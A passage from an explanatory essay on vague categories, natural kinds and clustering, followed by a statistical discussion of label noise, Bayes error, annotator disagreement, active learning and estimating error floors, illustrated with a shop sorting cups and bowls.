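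The most interesting objection is to the third premise. Labels are uses of the word "bowl" as well as evidence of how people use it, so if usage fixes meaning, enough labels could change what the word means. Hampton's explanation of vagueness makes this quite plausible. If borderline usage stays undefined because people seldom hear it, then a shop that displays a million labelled in-between vessels supplies the missing examples. Customers might learn to call everything over 11 centimetres a bowl, and in twenty years the vessel might clearly be one.

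This could happen, and the fourth step of the argument needs a qualification to allow for it. Labels can close an open case by changing the practice, but they would not thereby reveal an answer that was there all along. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov offer a helpful comparison in their criticism of epistemicism. A newborn child will eventually have a name, but it does not follow that there is already a right name for the parents to discover. If the shop's labels are going to help make the boundary, the shop should ask whether the boundary is a good one, and the labels themselves can't answer that. (Openly stipulating a definition is the quicker way to do the same thing.)

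### When the vague word is "safe"

Developers of AI systems have to apply words like "safe" and "fair", and more depends on where they draw those boundaries than on what counts as a bowl. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) use theories of vagueness to sort the ways people approach this task. They use "vagueness" to mean the lack of agreed categories for deciding whether a system is safe, which is broader than borderline cases, so much of what they discuss is disagreement about values.

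Dobbe and colleagues pair epistemicism with the hope that a machine can learn what people want by observing their choices. On this approach, there is a fact about which outcome is better, and developers are just uncertain about it. The paper pairs *refusal*, the outright rejection of a system, with the view that no description can capture everything that matters, and its example is critics who compare facial recognition to plutonium. It connects the many competing mathematical definitions of fairness with the view that each community sets its own meanings. Dobbe and colleagues think each approach captures part of the problem. They want developers to deliberate with the people a system affects and to treat dissent as useful information.

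The pairings are loose, since a developer can learn people's preferences without believing in hidden sharp boundaries. Dobbe and colleagues also write that, for an epistemicist, more information may help reveal where a boundary lies. Williamson denies this about borderline cases, so anyone who used his theory to justify collecting more preference data would be misreading it.

Their point about refusal does apply to labelling. An annotator who can only choose "safe" or "unsafe" can disagree with other annotators, but can't say that the two categories are the wrong ones for the case. If the shop's interface offers only "cup" and "bowl", a million more labels won't show whether any annotator objects to those options.

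## Does the world itself divide into the categories we label?

More labels show how people use the word "bowl", but the shop could study the vessels instead. If it measured every vessel it could find and there were many narrow ones, many wide ones and almost none in between, it could put the boundary between the two groups, and few vessels would be left to dispute. Realists hope that things fall into groups whatever people call them, and that enough observation will reveal the gaps between the groups.

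### Kinds with gaps between them

A *natural kind* is a grouping that reflects the structure of the world rather than human interests. The chemical elements are the usual examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) notes that a chlorine atom has 17 protons and an argon atom has 18, and no atom can have a number in between. Some philosophers think there must be gaps like this between all natural kinds, because if one kind shaded into the next, people would have to draw the line themselves. In the seventeenth century, John Locke expected "chasms" between genuine species but saw only smooth gradations between the species people named, which suggested to him that those divisions were conventional.

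Few of the categories that annotators apply are like chlorine. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser account, in which a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some underlying mechanism. Most birds have feathers, beaks and light bones and can fly, largely because they inherited these traits from the same ancestors. A penguin can't fly but has enough of the other traits to count as a bird. Boyd accepted that such clusters can have unclear edges, so his theory supports only a modest version of the hope, in which most things are clearly inside or clearly outside a kind.

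Some categories are useful because they let us infer other things about their members. If something is a duck, it probably has webbed feet, whereas white things have little in common except being white. Observation can also show that a familiar category is actually two. "Jade" turned out to cover two distinct minerals, which a survey of how people use the word would not have revealed.

### Words as compressed observations

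Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, described this idea geometrically in *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (2008). If each property of a thing is written as a number, the thing is a point in a space with one dimension per property. Robins form a dense clump in this space, with sparrows nearby and penguins further off. Yudkowsky thinks the clumps exist first and people form categories by noticing them. That is why people can use the word "bird" without a definition that fits all birds and nothing else.

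Having a word for a cluster of similar things saves effort. In *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky invents the word "wiggin" for a person with green eyes and black hair. If the two traits occur together no more often than by chance, and the combination predicts nothing further, the word doesn't help anyone infer anything. The word "human" does help, because we can infer a great deal about someone's anatomy from a glance at their shape and clothes. He therefore recommends drawing boundaries around unusually dense regions. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* adds that the boundaries should be simple, since a sufficiently contorted one could enclose exactly the examples seen so far and predict nothing about the next.

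On this account a category can be mistaken, and Yudkowsky says in *Where to Draw the Boundary?* that people who listed dolphins as fish made such a mistake. Zack Davis, who developed the account further in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019), judges them less harshly. Dolphins resemble fish in shape and habitat, though they resemble mammals in many other ways. A sailor who hears that dolphins live in water can correctly guess that they have fins, but one who infers that they lay eggs, as about 97% of known fish species do, will be wrong. Davis concludes that our values may determine which dimensions we attend to, but that the world determines where the clusters are in those dimensions.

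Davis also calculates how much information is lost when a boundary is badly placed. Suppose two thirds of jobs have low pay and a modest title, and the rest have high pay and the title "Vice President". The title then shows whether the pay is high or low, which is 0.918 bits of information (a fair coin toss gives one bit). If employers also give the title "Vice President" to half of the low-paid workers and change nothing else, the title provides only 0.25 bits about pay. That is almost three quarters less, even if everyone agrees on who is a Vice President.

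The shop could judge its own categories by how well the label "bowl" predicts things it cares about, such as how the vessel stacks or whether people will eat soup from it. This is a better test than a vote in some respects, but it doesn't guarantee a gap between categories. Davis accepts that if the points are spread fairly evenly, there will be real edge cases that nobody is sure how to classify.

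### One hump or two

Suppose two workshops each send the shop 5,000 vessels. One makes only cups and the other makes only bowls, so each vessel belongs to one group or the other, whatever anyone calls it. In each workshop the widths follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, so about two thirds of the vessels are within 2 centimetres of the workshop's average. The shop draws the line between cups and bowls at 12 centimetres, halfway between the two averages.

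| | Averages 4 standard deviations apart | Averages 1 standard deviation apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average width of cups | 8 cm | 11 cm |
| Average width of bowls | 16 cm | 13 cm |
| Vessels within half a centimetre of the cups' average | about 990 | about 1,590 |
| Vessels within half a centimetre of the line | about 280 | about 1,750 |
| Vessels on the wrong side of the line | 2.3% | 31% |

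When the averages are 8 and 16, the line is two standard deviations from each, and 2.3% of a normal distribution lies beyond that distance on one side. When they are 11 and 13, the line is half a standard deviation from each, and 31% lies beyond it. No other rule based on width alone has a lower error rate, so these figures are the Bayes errors.

Suppose the shop loses all record of which workshop made which vessel. In the first case it can still find the line, because a chart of the widths has two humps with a dip between them at 12. A computer can also find the line, even starting from a poor guess, such as 8 centimetres. It averages the widths on each side, which gives about 6.4 and 13.9, then moves the line halfway between those averages, to 10.1, and repeats. The line moves to 11.4, then to 11.9, and settles at 12. Methods like this, which look for groups in unlabelled data, are called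 *clustering*. Someone would still have to say which group to call "bowls", but one or two labels would be enough.

In the second case the chart has a single hump that peaks at 12. The line that best separates the workshops runs through the most crowded part of the data, so there is no dip. (For two equally common groups with equal spread, a dip appears only when the averages are more than two standard deviations apart.) More vessels make the hump smoother but don't split it.

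The computer's procedure would still put the line at 12, but it would do the same if all 10,000 vessels came from one workshop with an average of 12. It always returns a line, so the line alone isn't evidence of two groups.

There is one exception, because the hump in the second case is slightly flatter than a true bell curve. If the shop knew that each workshop's widths were exactly normal, tens of thousands of vessels could reveal the flattening, and still more could give a decent estimate of the two averages. But one workshop with slightly unusual widths could produce the same hump, so inferring two workshops depends on the assumption that each one's widths are normal, which the widths alone can't confirm.

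### Cedar

Even where there are gaps, there may be too many of them. The philosopher John Dupré has argued since the 1980s for *promiscuous realism*, the view that there are countless legitimate ways to sort things into kinds, and that many of these kinds cut across one another. In *Disorder*, Dupré (2025) gives the example of cedar. To a carpenter, cedar is a wood that resists rot and may repel moths. In Europe this wood generally comes from the genus *Cedrus*, in the pine family. In the United States it may come from a juniper or a kind of cypress. Botanists place these trees in three separate genera, but the carpenter isn't wrong to group them, because the woods do resist rot.

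Dupré insists that this is a form of realism, because carpenters didn't invent the resistance to rot. He differs from conventionalists, who think no classification reflects the world better than any other. His view is close to Davis's treatment of dolphins, since both hold that a thing can belong to several real clusters, and that which of them a word should pick out depends on our purposes.

A labelling question such as "Is this plank cedar?" may have no answer until someone says what the label is for. If the customer wants a wardrobe that keeps moths out, a test on moths is relevant and the tree's ancestry is not. Two annotators with different purposes could disagree about every juniper plank without either misreading the evidence. Stating the purpose in the guideline resolves this kind of disagreement.

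### Water in the eggplant

David Chapman, who writes an online book about the limits of rational methods, thinks that stating the purpose in advance will often fail. The book takes its title from a conversation about a refrigerator. One person asks if there is any water in it, and the other says yes, in the cells of the eggplant. In *Clouds and eggplants* Chapman argues that what counts as water depends on what you want it for. He says this isn't a borderline case of water, a gap in anyone's knowledge of the refrigerator, or a confusion between two meanings of "water".

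In another chapter on his site, Meaningness, David Chapman gives several reasons for concluding that the indefiniteness is "in the territory, not in the map". He argues that the world at the scale of eggplants has no natural boundaries along which to divide it.

Attempts to write exact definitions leave unclear cases. If botanists define a fruit as a seed-bearing structure that is part of a flowering plant, it is unclear whether a seedless banana is a fruit, or whether an eggplant is still part of the plant after someone picks it. Each fix uses more words, such as "part", that need their own definitions. Separating a word's senses doesn't solve the problem either. The *Oxford English Dictionary* distinguishes 645 senses of "run", and Chapman thinks that each sense of an ordinary word remains indefinite.

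Things also differ in more ways than anyone can list. Baldness, for example, depends on how a person's hairs are arranged as well as how many there are, though philosophers often treat it as a matter of number. Chapman imagines Daniel, who has 10,000 hairs, mostly at the back of his head, and Erika, who has 8,000 spread evenly. Daniel may count as mostly bald and Erika as having thin hair, although she has fewer. In another case, some further detail might matter.

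The last is that people categorise things in order to act. A cook with an old eggplant needs to know whether it will make a decent moussaka, and the answer may depend on how badly the cook wants moussaka. No one can list every purpose and situation in advance, so no definition can cover them all. Chapman still thinks some categorisations are wrong, such as calling the planet Pluto an eggplant.

These are good reasons to doubt that everyday categories have exact edges, but "no joints" seems too strong. An eggplant rots into mush gradually, with no precise moment when it stops being an eggplant. But nothing at the greengrocer's is halfway between an eggplant and a lemon. A cluster can have a blurred edge and still have almost nothing between it and the next cluster, and that gap matters more to someone sorting vegetables.

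Davis's distinction also answers part of the argument from purpose. The cook's purpose determines that bitterness and texture matter, but how bitter the eggplant is doesn't depend on what the cook wants. Observation can then show whether eggplants fall into a usable group and a spoiled group or vary smoothly between the two. Chapman says that deciding what counts as water or baldness is usually easy in a specific situation. Both sides accept that a purpose determines which properties matter, but they differ over how often people then find a gap between groups. That is an empirical question, and the answer is probably different for vessels, vegetables and hair.

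Chapman's point about unlisted purposes is harder to answer. The shop knows why it is sorting vessels, but people who publish a labelled dataset for others often have to fix the categories before they know what the labels will be used for.

### Who chooses the features?

Clustering needs a measure of how similar two things are, and the resulting groups can change with the units. Suppose vessel A is 10 centimetres wide and weighs 300 grams, B is 12 centimetres wide and weighs 300 grams, and C is 10 centimetres wide and weighs 305 grams. With width in centimetres and weight in grams, A is 2 units from B and 5 from C, so A belongs with B. If the same widths are entered in millimetres, A is 20 units from B and still 5 from C, so A belongs with C.

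The main objection to the realist's hope is that someone has to choose the features and their weights before the computer can find any clusters, so the clusters may only reflect that choice. One reader of *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* asked Yudkowsky which distance measure he meant. He replied that some methods don't need one, and that for those that do, researchers commonly rescale every feature to have the same spread, which he called ad hoc. Rescaling solves the problem of units, but it treats every feature as equally important. If the shop records the vessel's width and twenty facts about its glaze, the computer will probably sort by glaze. Chapman makes the same complaint about colour: vermilion differs from a central red mainly in hue and crimson mainly in lightness, and without a practical purpose, no weighting of hue against lightness can establish which is the truer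 red. Yudkowsky concedes in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* that his advice is somewhat circular, because nobody can judge where observations are dense without already having divided them up a little.

The best reply is that people can discover which features are good, because good features predict many others. A vessel's width helps predict its weight, its capacity, whether it has a handle and what people put in it, while its stock number predicts none of these. The shop can learn this from unlabelled vessels by checking which measurements vary together.

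Combining features can also separate groups that no single feature separates well. Suppose the shop measures 16 features that vary independently within each group, and the average cup and the average bowl are only one standard deviation apart on each. Each feature's chart has a single hump, and sorting by any one feature gives 31% error. If the shop rescales each feature to a standard deviation of 1 within the groups and adds up all 16, the two averages are 16 apart. The standard deviation of the total within each group is only √16 = 4, because the independent variations partly cancel. The groups are therefore four standard deviations apart, so the total's chart has two humps and the error falls to 2.3%. The shop could have suspected the grouping without any labels, because it alone gives every pair of features a correlation of 0.2 in the mixed pile.

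This reply answers much of the objection, but not all of it. The shop can only check features it thought to measure, and twenty descriptions of the same glaze will predict one another very well. Even good prediction shows only that a dimension is worth attending to. Showing a natural place to divide it takes a dip in the data. If vessels came in every size from small to large, width, weight and capacity would still predict one another, and the 16 features could show the same correlations of 0.2, but their total could have a single hump and no dip.

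In *Kind concepts as idealised models*, the philosopher Ellen Clarke (2025) doubts that data ever determine where a category ends. She compares a concept to a line on a graph, which goes beyond the dots it connects. When Socrates died, he probably stopped talking before he stopped thinking, and stopped breathing before his heart stopped, while many of his cells kept working for hours. The facts leave a range of possible moments of death, and people choose one. This seems right about death. Clarke also says that no experiment will determine whether a substance is lithium, because someone must first choose the boundary, though she allows that some choices are sillier than others. But chemists had very good reason to sort elements by their number of protons, which predicts much of how an element behaves. Once they had made that choice, experiments could settle whether a sample was lithium.

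### Snakes, lemons and Pluto

How much the world contributes to a boundary therefore varies from case to case. The realist's view is strongest in cases like the coral snake and the scarlet kingsnake, which both live in the southeastern United States. Both have bands of red, yellow and black, but the coral snake is venomous and the kingsnake is harmless. A photographer who wants striking pictures may reasonably group them as "red banded snakes", since they form something like a cluster on colour alone, but a person who handles snakes must tell them apart.

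Observation settled nearly everything in this case. The snakes belong to different families and differ in their fangs, venom and ancestry, with no intermediate animals. Observation also produced a convenient test, since red bands touch yellow ones on the local coral snakes and black ones on the kingsnakes. This test is unreliable for coral snakes in other parts of the world. People still had to decide whether the difference mattered, but that is an easy decision for anyone about to handle the snake. If a dataset has only the photographer's category, though, more labels in that category will never separate the two animals.

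Species in general divide less neatly. Dupré describes tracing a tortoise's ancestors back to the last one it shares with an oak tree, then following the other branch forward to the oak. There are few if any sudden jumps along the way. Tortoises and oaks are easy to tell apart today because the intermediate forms are dead. The huge gap between them exists among living things but not in the full history, so whether data show a gap depends on which population they come from. The shop's data might likewise show two distinct humps only because it buys from two factories.

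Living species can also mix. The Meyer lemon is a cross between a citron and a mandarin-pomelo hybrid. Research has traced lemons and their relatives to four ancestral species, but this didn't settle whether a Meyer lemon is a lemon. In ordinary language it is one, and people who want lemon juice have no reason to change that.

Dupré reports that more than two dozen species concepts are in circulation among biologists. Some rely on evolutionary history, and others on ecology, physiology or genetics. Applying different concepts can give different boundaries between species, and he thinks no single concept will serve every legitimate purpose. Robert Wilson criticised this pluralism in *Promiscuous Realism* (1996). In a reply, Dupré (1996) accepted that biologists might yet converge on one concept, but thought the evidence against this was stronger than Wilson allowed. Dupré (1999) still recommends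 keeping one general scheme for recording and sharing information, but denies that it is uniquely correct. Genetic data can show that two populations separated long ago and still exchange genes, but biologists have to decide how much exchange is compatible with being two species.

Astronomers made a similar decision about planets. In 2005 they announced the discovery of Eris, a body beyond Neptune that seemed slightly larger than Pluto. If Pluto was a planet, Eris seemed to be one too, and astronomers would probably find more such bodies. In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted to define a planet in our solar system as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the third condition because it shares its region with many other icy bodies.

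The vote had a physical basis. The astronomer Steven Soter calculated in 2006 that each of the eight planets has thousands of times the mass of everything else in its orbital zone, not counting moons. Pluto has less than a tenth of the mass of its neighbours, and even Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, has only about a third. On this measure, a huge gap separates the eight planets from everything else, and it existed before the vote. There is no such gap in roundness. The asteroid Vesta, for example, is nearly round apart from the damage from enormous impacts.

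The vote decided which of these features should define the word "planet". More precise measurements later showed that Eris is slightly smaller than Pluto but more massive, and neither fact affected that choice. Astronomers who study how bodies shape one another's orbits have good reason to prefer the 2006 definition. Some planetary geologists, who study what happens on and inside round worlds, prefer to define planets by roundness, regardless of orbit, which would give the solar system more than a hundred planets, including our Moon.

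## What do more labelled examples achieve?

Measuring more vessels can reveal a line between cups and bowls only if there is a gap between their measurements. If there isn't, the shop has to rely on labels, and the usual advice is to buy more. More labels make a program better at predicting what annotators will say, but how much better depends on how often the annotators disagree.

### The floor under the error rate

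Statisticians write η(x) (eta) for the probability that a randomly chosen annotator labels item x "yes". If 60% of the annotators would answer "yes" when asked whether the disputed vessel is a bowl, its η is 0.6.

A program that must answer "yes" or "no" does best to give the more common answer. It still disagrees with a random annotator whenever that person is in the minority, which happens with probability η or 1 − η, whichever is smaller. The average of these probabilities over all items is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any program can reach:

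Bayes error = E[min(η(x), 1 − η(x))]

Here E means the average over items, and min means the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose the shop's photographs fall into three groups.

| Share of photographs | η | Error of the best answer | Contribution to the floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 0.9 | 10% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 50% | 5% |
| All | | | 7% |

The floor is 7%, and most of it comes from the tenth of the photographs on which annotators split evenly. A program that reaches the floor matches 93% of the labels. Two random annotators agree on only 91.4% of the photographs, because where η = 0.9 they agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A model can therefore match people's labels more often than people match one another, even without any information that the annotators lack.

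Real programs do worse than the floor, partly because they have seen too few examples to know which answer is more common for every kind of item. The difference between a program's error rate and the floor is its *excess error*, and this is the part that more examples shrink. In the standard theory, the guaranteed excess error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many. If the shop's program has an error rate of 11% after 9,000 examples, it might reach 9% after 36,000 and 8% after 144,000, but it will never average less than 7%. (The guarantee covers the worst case, and real programs often improve faster. It also assumes that the program is flexible enough to represent the best rule.)

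### Slips that cancel out

Some of the labels will be slips, and it may seem that a program trained on wrong labels must learn wrong answers. If the slips are random, it doesn't. Suppose each annotator's answer flips with probability ρ (the Greek letter rho). An item then gets a "yes" if the annotator means "yes" and doesn't slip, or means "no" and does. The probability of a recorded "yes" is

(1 − ρ)η + ρ(1 − η) = (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ

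With ρ at 0.1, an η of 1 becomes 0.9, an η of 0.6 becomes 0.58, and an η of 0.5 stays at 0.5. Every other share moves towards one half, but none crosses it as long as ρ is less than one half. The more common answer to each item therefore stays the same, as does the best classifier, and a program will learn it from enough examples.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved that this also holds when the slip rate varies from item to item. For example, annotators may slip more often on blurry photographs, as long as on each photograph they are as likely to turn a "yes" into a "no" as the reverse, and do so less than half the time. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) shows that with more than two categories, the condition is that slips don't change which label is most probable for each item.

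Random slips still increase the number of labels needed. At a slip rate of 0.4, an η of 0.6 becomes 0.52, which is five times closer to an even split, so detecting the difference takes about 25 times as many labels. Slips in the test labels also raise a good program's measured error rate. With a slip rate of 0.1, the best classifier's answers for the shop's photographs would differ from 15.6% of the recorded labels instead of 7%, even though the answers themselves would be the same.

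The guarantee also covers only a cut-off of one half. The shop might instead want to find every vessel that at least 10% of people would call a bowl. With a slip rate of 0.1, every vessel's recorded share is at least 10%, so a 10% cut-off would select them all. The right cut-off for the recorded shares is 18%, but the shop can calculate this only if it knows the slip rate.

### Errors that don't cancel out

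More labels don't correct errors that mostly go one way on certain items. Suppose that when annotators label photographs taken from above, they mistakenly say "cup" in 40% of the cases where they would otherwise say "bowl", and never make the opposite mistake. A vessel that 80% of them would call a bowl if they held it then gets the label "bowl" from only 48% (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48), so "cup" becomes the more common label. A program trained on a million such photographs will learn to say "cup", and extra examples only make it more certain to do so.

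The shop can't detect the problem from the labels alone. A recorded share of 48% could come from this vessel, or from one that would divide people almost evenly even if they held it. Im and Grigas (2023) proved a general limit of this kind in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*. When labelling errors can depend on both the item and its label, no amount of data is guaranteed to remove an error proportional to the average rate of wrong labels. To do better, the shop needs some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

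*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) found that more examples reduce excess error where labelling errors leave the more common answer in place, though more slowly if the errors have narrowed the majority. The excess error remains where labelling errors reverse that answer. With two categories and the answer reversed for 4% of items, every method has a worst-case excess error of at least 2 percentage points, however much data it has. The paper also found that, in the worst case, no method does much better than ordinary training that ignores the errors.

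These theorems require a "clean" label to compare with the recorded one. For the photograph from above, that could be the label an annotator would give while holding the vessel. For the vessel that people still disagree about when they hold it, the 60 to 40 split itself can serve as the clean label. This doesn't settle which side is right, and the theorems don't depend on the answer.

People's mistakes depend on the item. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as "cat" and "truck". Each image got three labels. About 18% of the single labels differed from the official ones, and taking the majority of three cut this to 9.03%. If every image had been equally likely to be mislabelled, the majority would have been wrong at most 8.3%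 of the time, so the mistakes must have been concentrated on particular images. The researchers also grouped the images within each category by appearance and found that the pattern of mistakes varied between groups far more than chance would explain.

Labels with human errors were harder to learn from than labels with random errors. When Wei and colleagues trained a standard network on one human label per image, it got about 85% to 86% of the test images right. It scored 4.5 to 6 percentage points higher when they replaced the human errors with random ones that mixed up the same categories at the same rates.

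But better methods recovered most of the loss. One called DivideMix, which sorts out the labels that look wrong and treats those images as unlabelled, scored about 95.2% with single human labels and 95.4% with the official ones. It can do this because most images that look alike have correct labels. A related collection with 100 categories was less kind to it: 40% of the workers' labels differed from the official ones, and its score fell from 76.9% to 71.1%. For "pine tree", "shrew" and "streetcar", the most common label was a wrong one. (Some of the "wrong" labels are perfectly defensible. Workers often wrote "man" for a photograph of a man holding a flatfish, when the official label was "flatfish".)

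The cause of labelling errors seems to matter as well as their number. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) deliberately degraded images and had a pool of classifiers label them. As the contrast drops, for example, a dog loses the details of its fur and snout and starts to look like a black cat. DivideMix and another popular method for training on mislabelled data failed on some of these datasets in ways they did not when a similar share of errors came from unreliable raters. The annotators were programs, so the test is only indirect evidence about people, but it suggests that these methods work less well when the image itself is misleading.

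### More votes on the same vessel

The shop can ask more people to label the photographs it already has instead of buying labels for new ones. The table gives the probability that the majority vote matches the answer more common among annotators in general.

| η | 3 votes | 5 votes | 101 votes | Votes that guarantee 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.99 | over 0.99 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.98 | about 150 |
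| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.58 | about 15,000 |

The last column comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. If η is a distance d from one half, the chance that the less common answer wins a vote of n people is at most e^(−2nd²). Making this less than 5% takes about 1.5/d² votes, which is 150 when d is 0.1 and 15,000 when it is 0.01. The inequality overestimates the number needed, and about 65 and 6,800 votes would be enough. If η is exactly 0.5, no number of votes is enough, because neither answer is more common.

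Going from 5 votes to 101 on the disputed vessel therefore helps if the shop wants to know what most annotators think. But about 40 of the 101 will still say it isn't a bowl, and there is a 40% chance that the next annotator will say the same.

Finding the more common answer also reduces error less when it takes more votes. If 60% of labellers would give the same answer for a vessel, finding that answer cuts the error on that vessel from 60% to 40%. If only 51% would, it takes about a hundred times as many votes, and the error falls only from 51% to 49%.

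With enough votes on vessels of different widths, the shop can measure as precisely as it likes the width at which the majority changes its answer, perhaps 11.6 centimetres. Like Max's switching point, this width is a fact about the annotators, and another group's might be different. The figure is still useful if the shop wants its shelves to match what most customers expect and its customers resemble its annotators.

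For training a program, labelling new items is often more useful than collecting more labels for the same items. People disagree in nearly the same way about vessels 11.9 and 12.1 centimetres across, so the program can pool those labels much as if they were all for one vessel. New items may also include shapes that were missing from the training data.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how much extra labels help a model predict how a panel of annotators will label an item. In three collections of emotion labels, one additional label reduced the loss by 0.583, 0.578 and 0.180, and a second reduced it by a further 0.221, 0.184 and 0.069. When the goal was to predict as many panels as possible on a fixed budget, spreading the labels across items beat concentrating them at all 15 budgets tested, with a statistically significant advantage at 14. The paper warns against treating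 this as a universal rule.

When testing models, the choice between labelling more items and collecting more ratings per item can depend on the measure used. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulated data to study how many labels it takes to show that one model matches human judgements better than another. Extra ratings per item helped more than extra items when the measure was the average distance from people's ratings, and a test with 1,000 items then needed at least 25 raters per item. Extra items helped more when the measure was how often one model beat the other.

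If the shop spreads its labels by buying only one per photograph, it also never sees two people disagree about the same vessel. It may learn that vessels of a certain width get mixed labels, but it will struggle to tell whether people disagree about each vessel or whether the vessels differ in some way it hasn't recorded.

### Buying labels where the model is unsure

*Active learning* lets the model help choose which items people label next. In its best-known form, *uncertainty sampling*, the model trains on a few labelled items, then picks the items whose predicted probability of belonging to the category is closest to one half. People label those items, and the process repeats.

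When the boundary is sharp, choosing which examples to label can save many labels. For example, the halving procedure located Max's switch to within a thousandth in ten questions. Asking about randomly chosen numbers would take about 2,000 questions on average to do as well.

Choosing which examples to label by how uncertain the model is can waste labels when a category's boundary is vague. A model may give a vessel a probability of 0.5 because its training data included few similar vessels, or because the data included many and annotators split evenly over them. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty *epistemic* and the second *aleatoric*. More labels reduce only the epistemic kind, but the probability alone doesn't distinguish the two.

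Imagine the shop has 10,000 photographs divided as in the first table, so that 1,000 of them have an η of 0.5. Once the model has learned the easier ones, its probabilities for those 1,000 will stay close to one half, and uncertainty sampling will keep choosing them. The next 1,000 labels could all be the equivalent of coin tosses. They would leave untouched the 5 percentage points that these photographs contribute to the floor. (If the shop is trying to find out where opinion divides, these are exactly the labels it should buy.)

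Annotators are also most likely to make mistakes at the boundary, a situation that *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) sets out to test. It cites earlier evidence that an active learning method can work well with one labelling budget and do worse than random selection with another. A review of the field, *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025), argues that traditional active learning makes assumptions about labels that researchers rarely state. The review calls for methods that account for variation between annotators, but doesn't offer a finished one.

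Avoiding the boundary isn't a good solution either, at least for people. Patterson and Karuza note in *Schrödinger's Category* that people who choose their own examples usually look near a category's boundary. In their experiment, two "teachers" gave conflicting labels in a zone around the category, and learners instead took most of their examples from deep inside the category. These learners understood the category less well than learners who had a sharp boundary, even outside the disputed zone. The shop could reasonably compromise by choosing some photographs at random and getting two or three labels for each photograph that is hard for the model to classify. If people disagree about most of the hard ones, the shop can spend the rest of the money elsewhere.

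### Estimating the floor

An error rate of 8% is nearly perfect if the floor is 7% but rather poor if the floor is 1%, so the shop would like to know its floor before paying for more data. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) proposed a simple way to estimate the floor for two categories, by averaging the share of annotators in the minority across all items. This doesn't require a trained model or the photographs. If the shares were exact, 10,000 items would give the floor to within 0.7 percentage points with 95% confidence.

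The shares are never exact because they come from a limited number of votes, and this makes the estimated floor too low on average. With one label per item, there is no minority, so the estimated floor is zero. With three labels for an item whose η is 0.5, the vote is unanimous a quarter of the time and two to one otherwise, so the average minority share is 0.25 instead of 0.5. With 50 labels it is about 0.44. The underestimate is much smaller for items with a clear majority.

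A second problem appeared when Ishida and colleagues applied their method to CIFAR-10H, which has labels from about 50 people for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. They merged the ten categories into two, such as animals and artefacts, and compared the estimated floor with the error rate of a Vision Transformer, a strong image model at the time. The model's error was below the floor, which should be impossible. They suspected that the model had been tuned to the test images, but its error was still below the floor on a new set of photographs.

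This happened because the two sets of labels were made differently. CIFAR-10's creators searched the internet for each category by name, shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, and asked people to remove any that were mislabelled. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken pictures and had to choose among ten categories, so they were less sure. When Ishida and colleagues scored the model against labels drawn from CIFAR-10H, its error rose to about the estimated floor or slightly above it. The estimate was therefore a reasonable floor for predicting the CIFAR-10H annotators' labels, but not the original ones.

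In a follow-up, *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) showed that too few votes could not have caused this. They proved that for two-class CIFAR-10, with about 50 labels per image, the estimate is at most 0.00276 too low on average, or about a quarter of a percentage point. The earlier bound was 0.557, which is useless because the error rate can't exceed 0.5. Sampling also pushes the estimate down, whereas the shrunken pictures pushed it above the model's error of 0.05%. But the new bound covers only the error from sampling votes, and it assumes that the votes come from the same process as the labels the model has to predict.

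Ushio and colleagues propose a correction that uses one label per image from the original process. It rescales the annotators' shares to fit those labels but keeps the images in the same order, from least to most likely "yes". If that order is right, the corrected estimate approaches the true floor as the number of images grows. The order matters because shares can match the labels on average and still be badly wrong. For example, if half the photographs clearly show animals and half clearly show artefacts, giving every photograph a 50% chance of being an animal is correct on average but implies a floor of 50%, when the true floor is zero.

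Texts usually have far fewer labels than the CIFAR-10H images, which makes their floor harder to estimate. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) studied GoEmotions, a collection of about 58,000 short texts with an average of 3.4 annotators each. With seven emotion categories, the floor was 0.258 when calculated directly from the share of annotators who chose each category, and 0.391 with a method that allows for the small number of votes. The study's main classifier had an error rate of 0.388, which is close to the second estimate but well above the first, so whether it still had room to improve depends on which estimate is used.

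To allow for this uncertainty, Inoshita estimated the floor from some of the annotators, scored the classifier against the others, subtracted an estimate of the slips, and took the lowest result. By this estimate, at least about 33% of the classifier's error was irreducible. Subtracting slips made a large difference in other collections. Irony at first seemed to have a higher floor than offensiveness, but after the correction the two were almost equal, at 0.139 and 0.137. Much of the apparent disagreement about irony may therefore have been carelessness. However, with only a few votes per text, Inoshita could not fully separate slips from the effects of a small sample.

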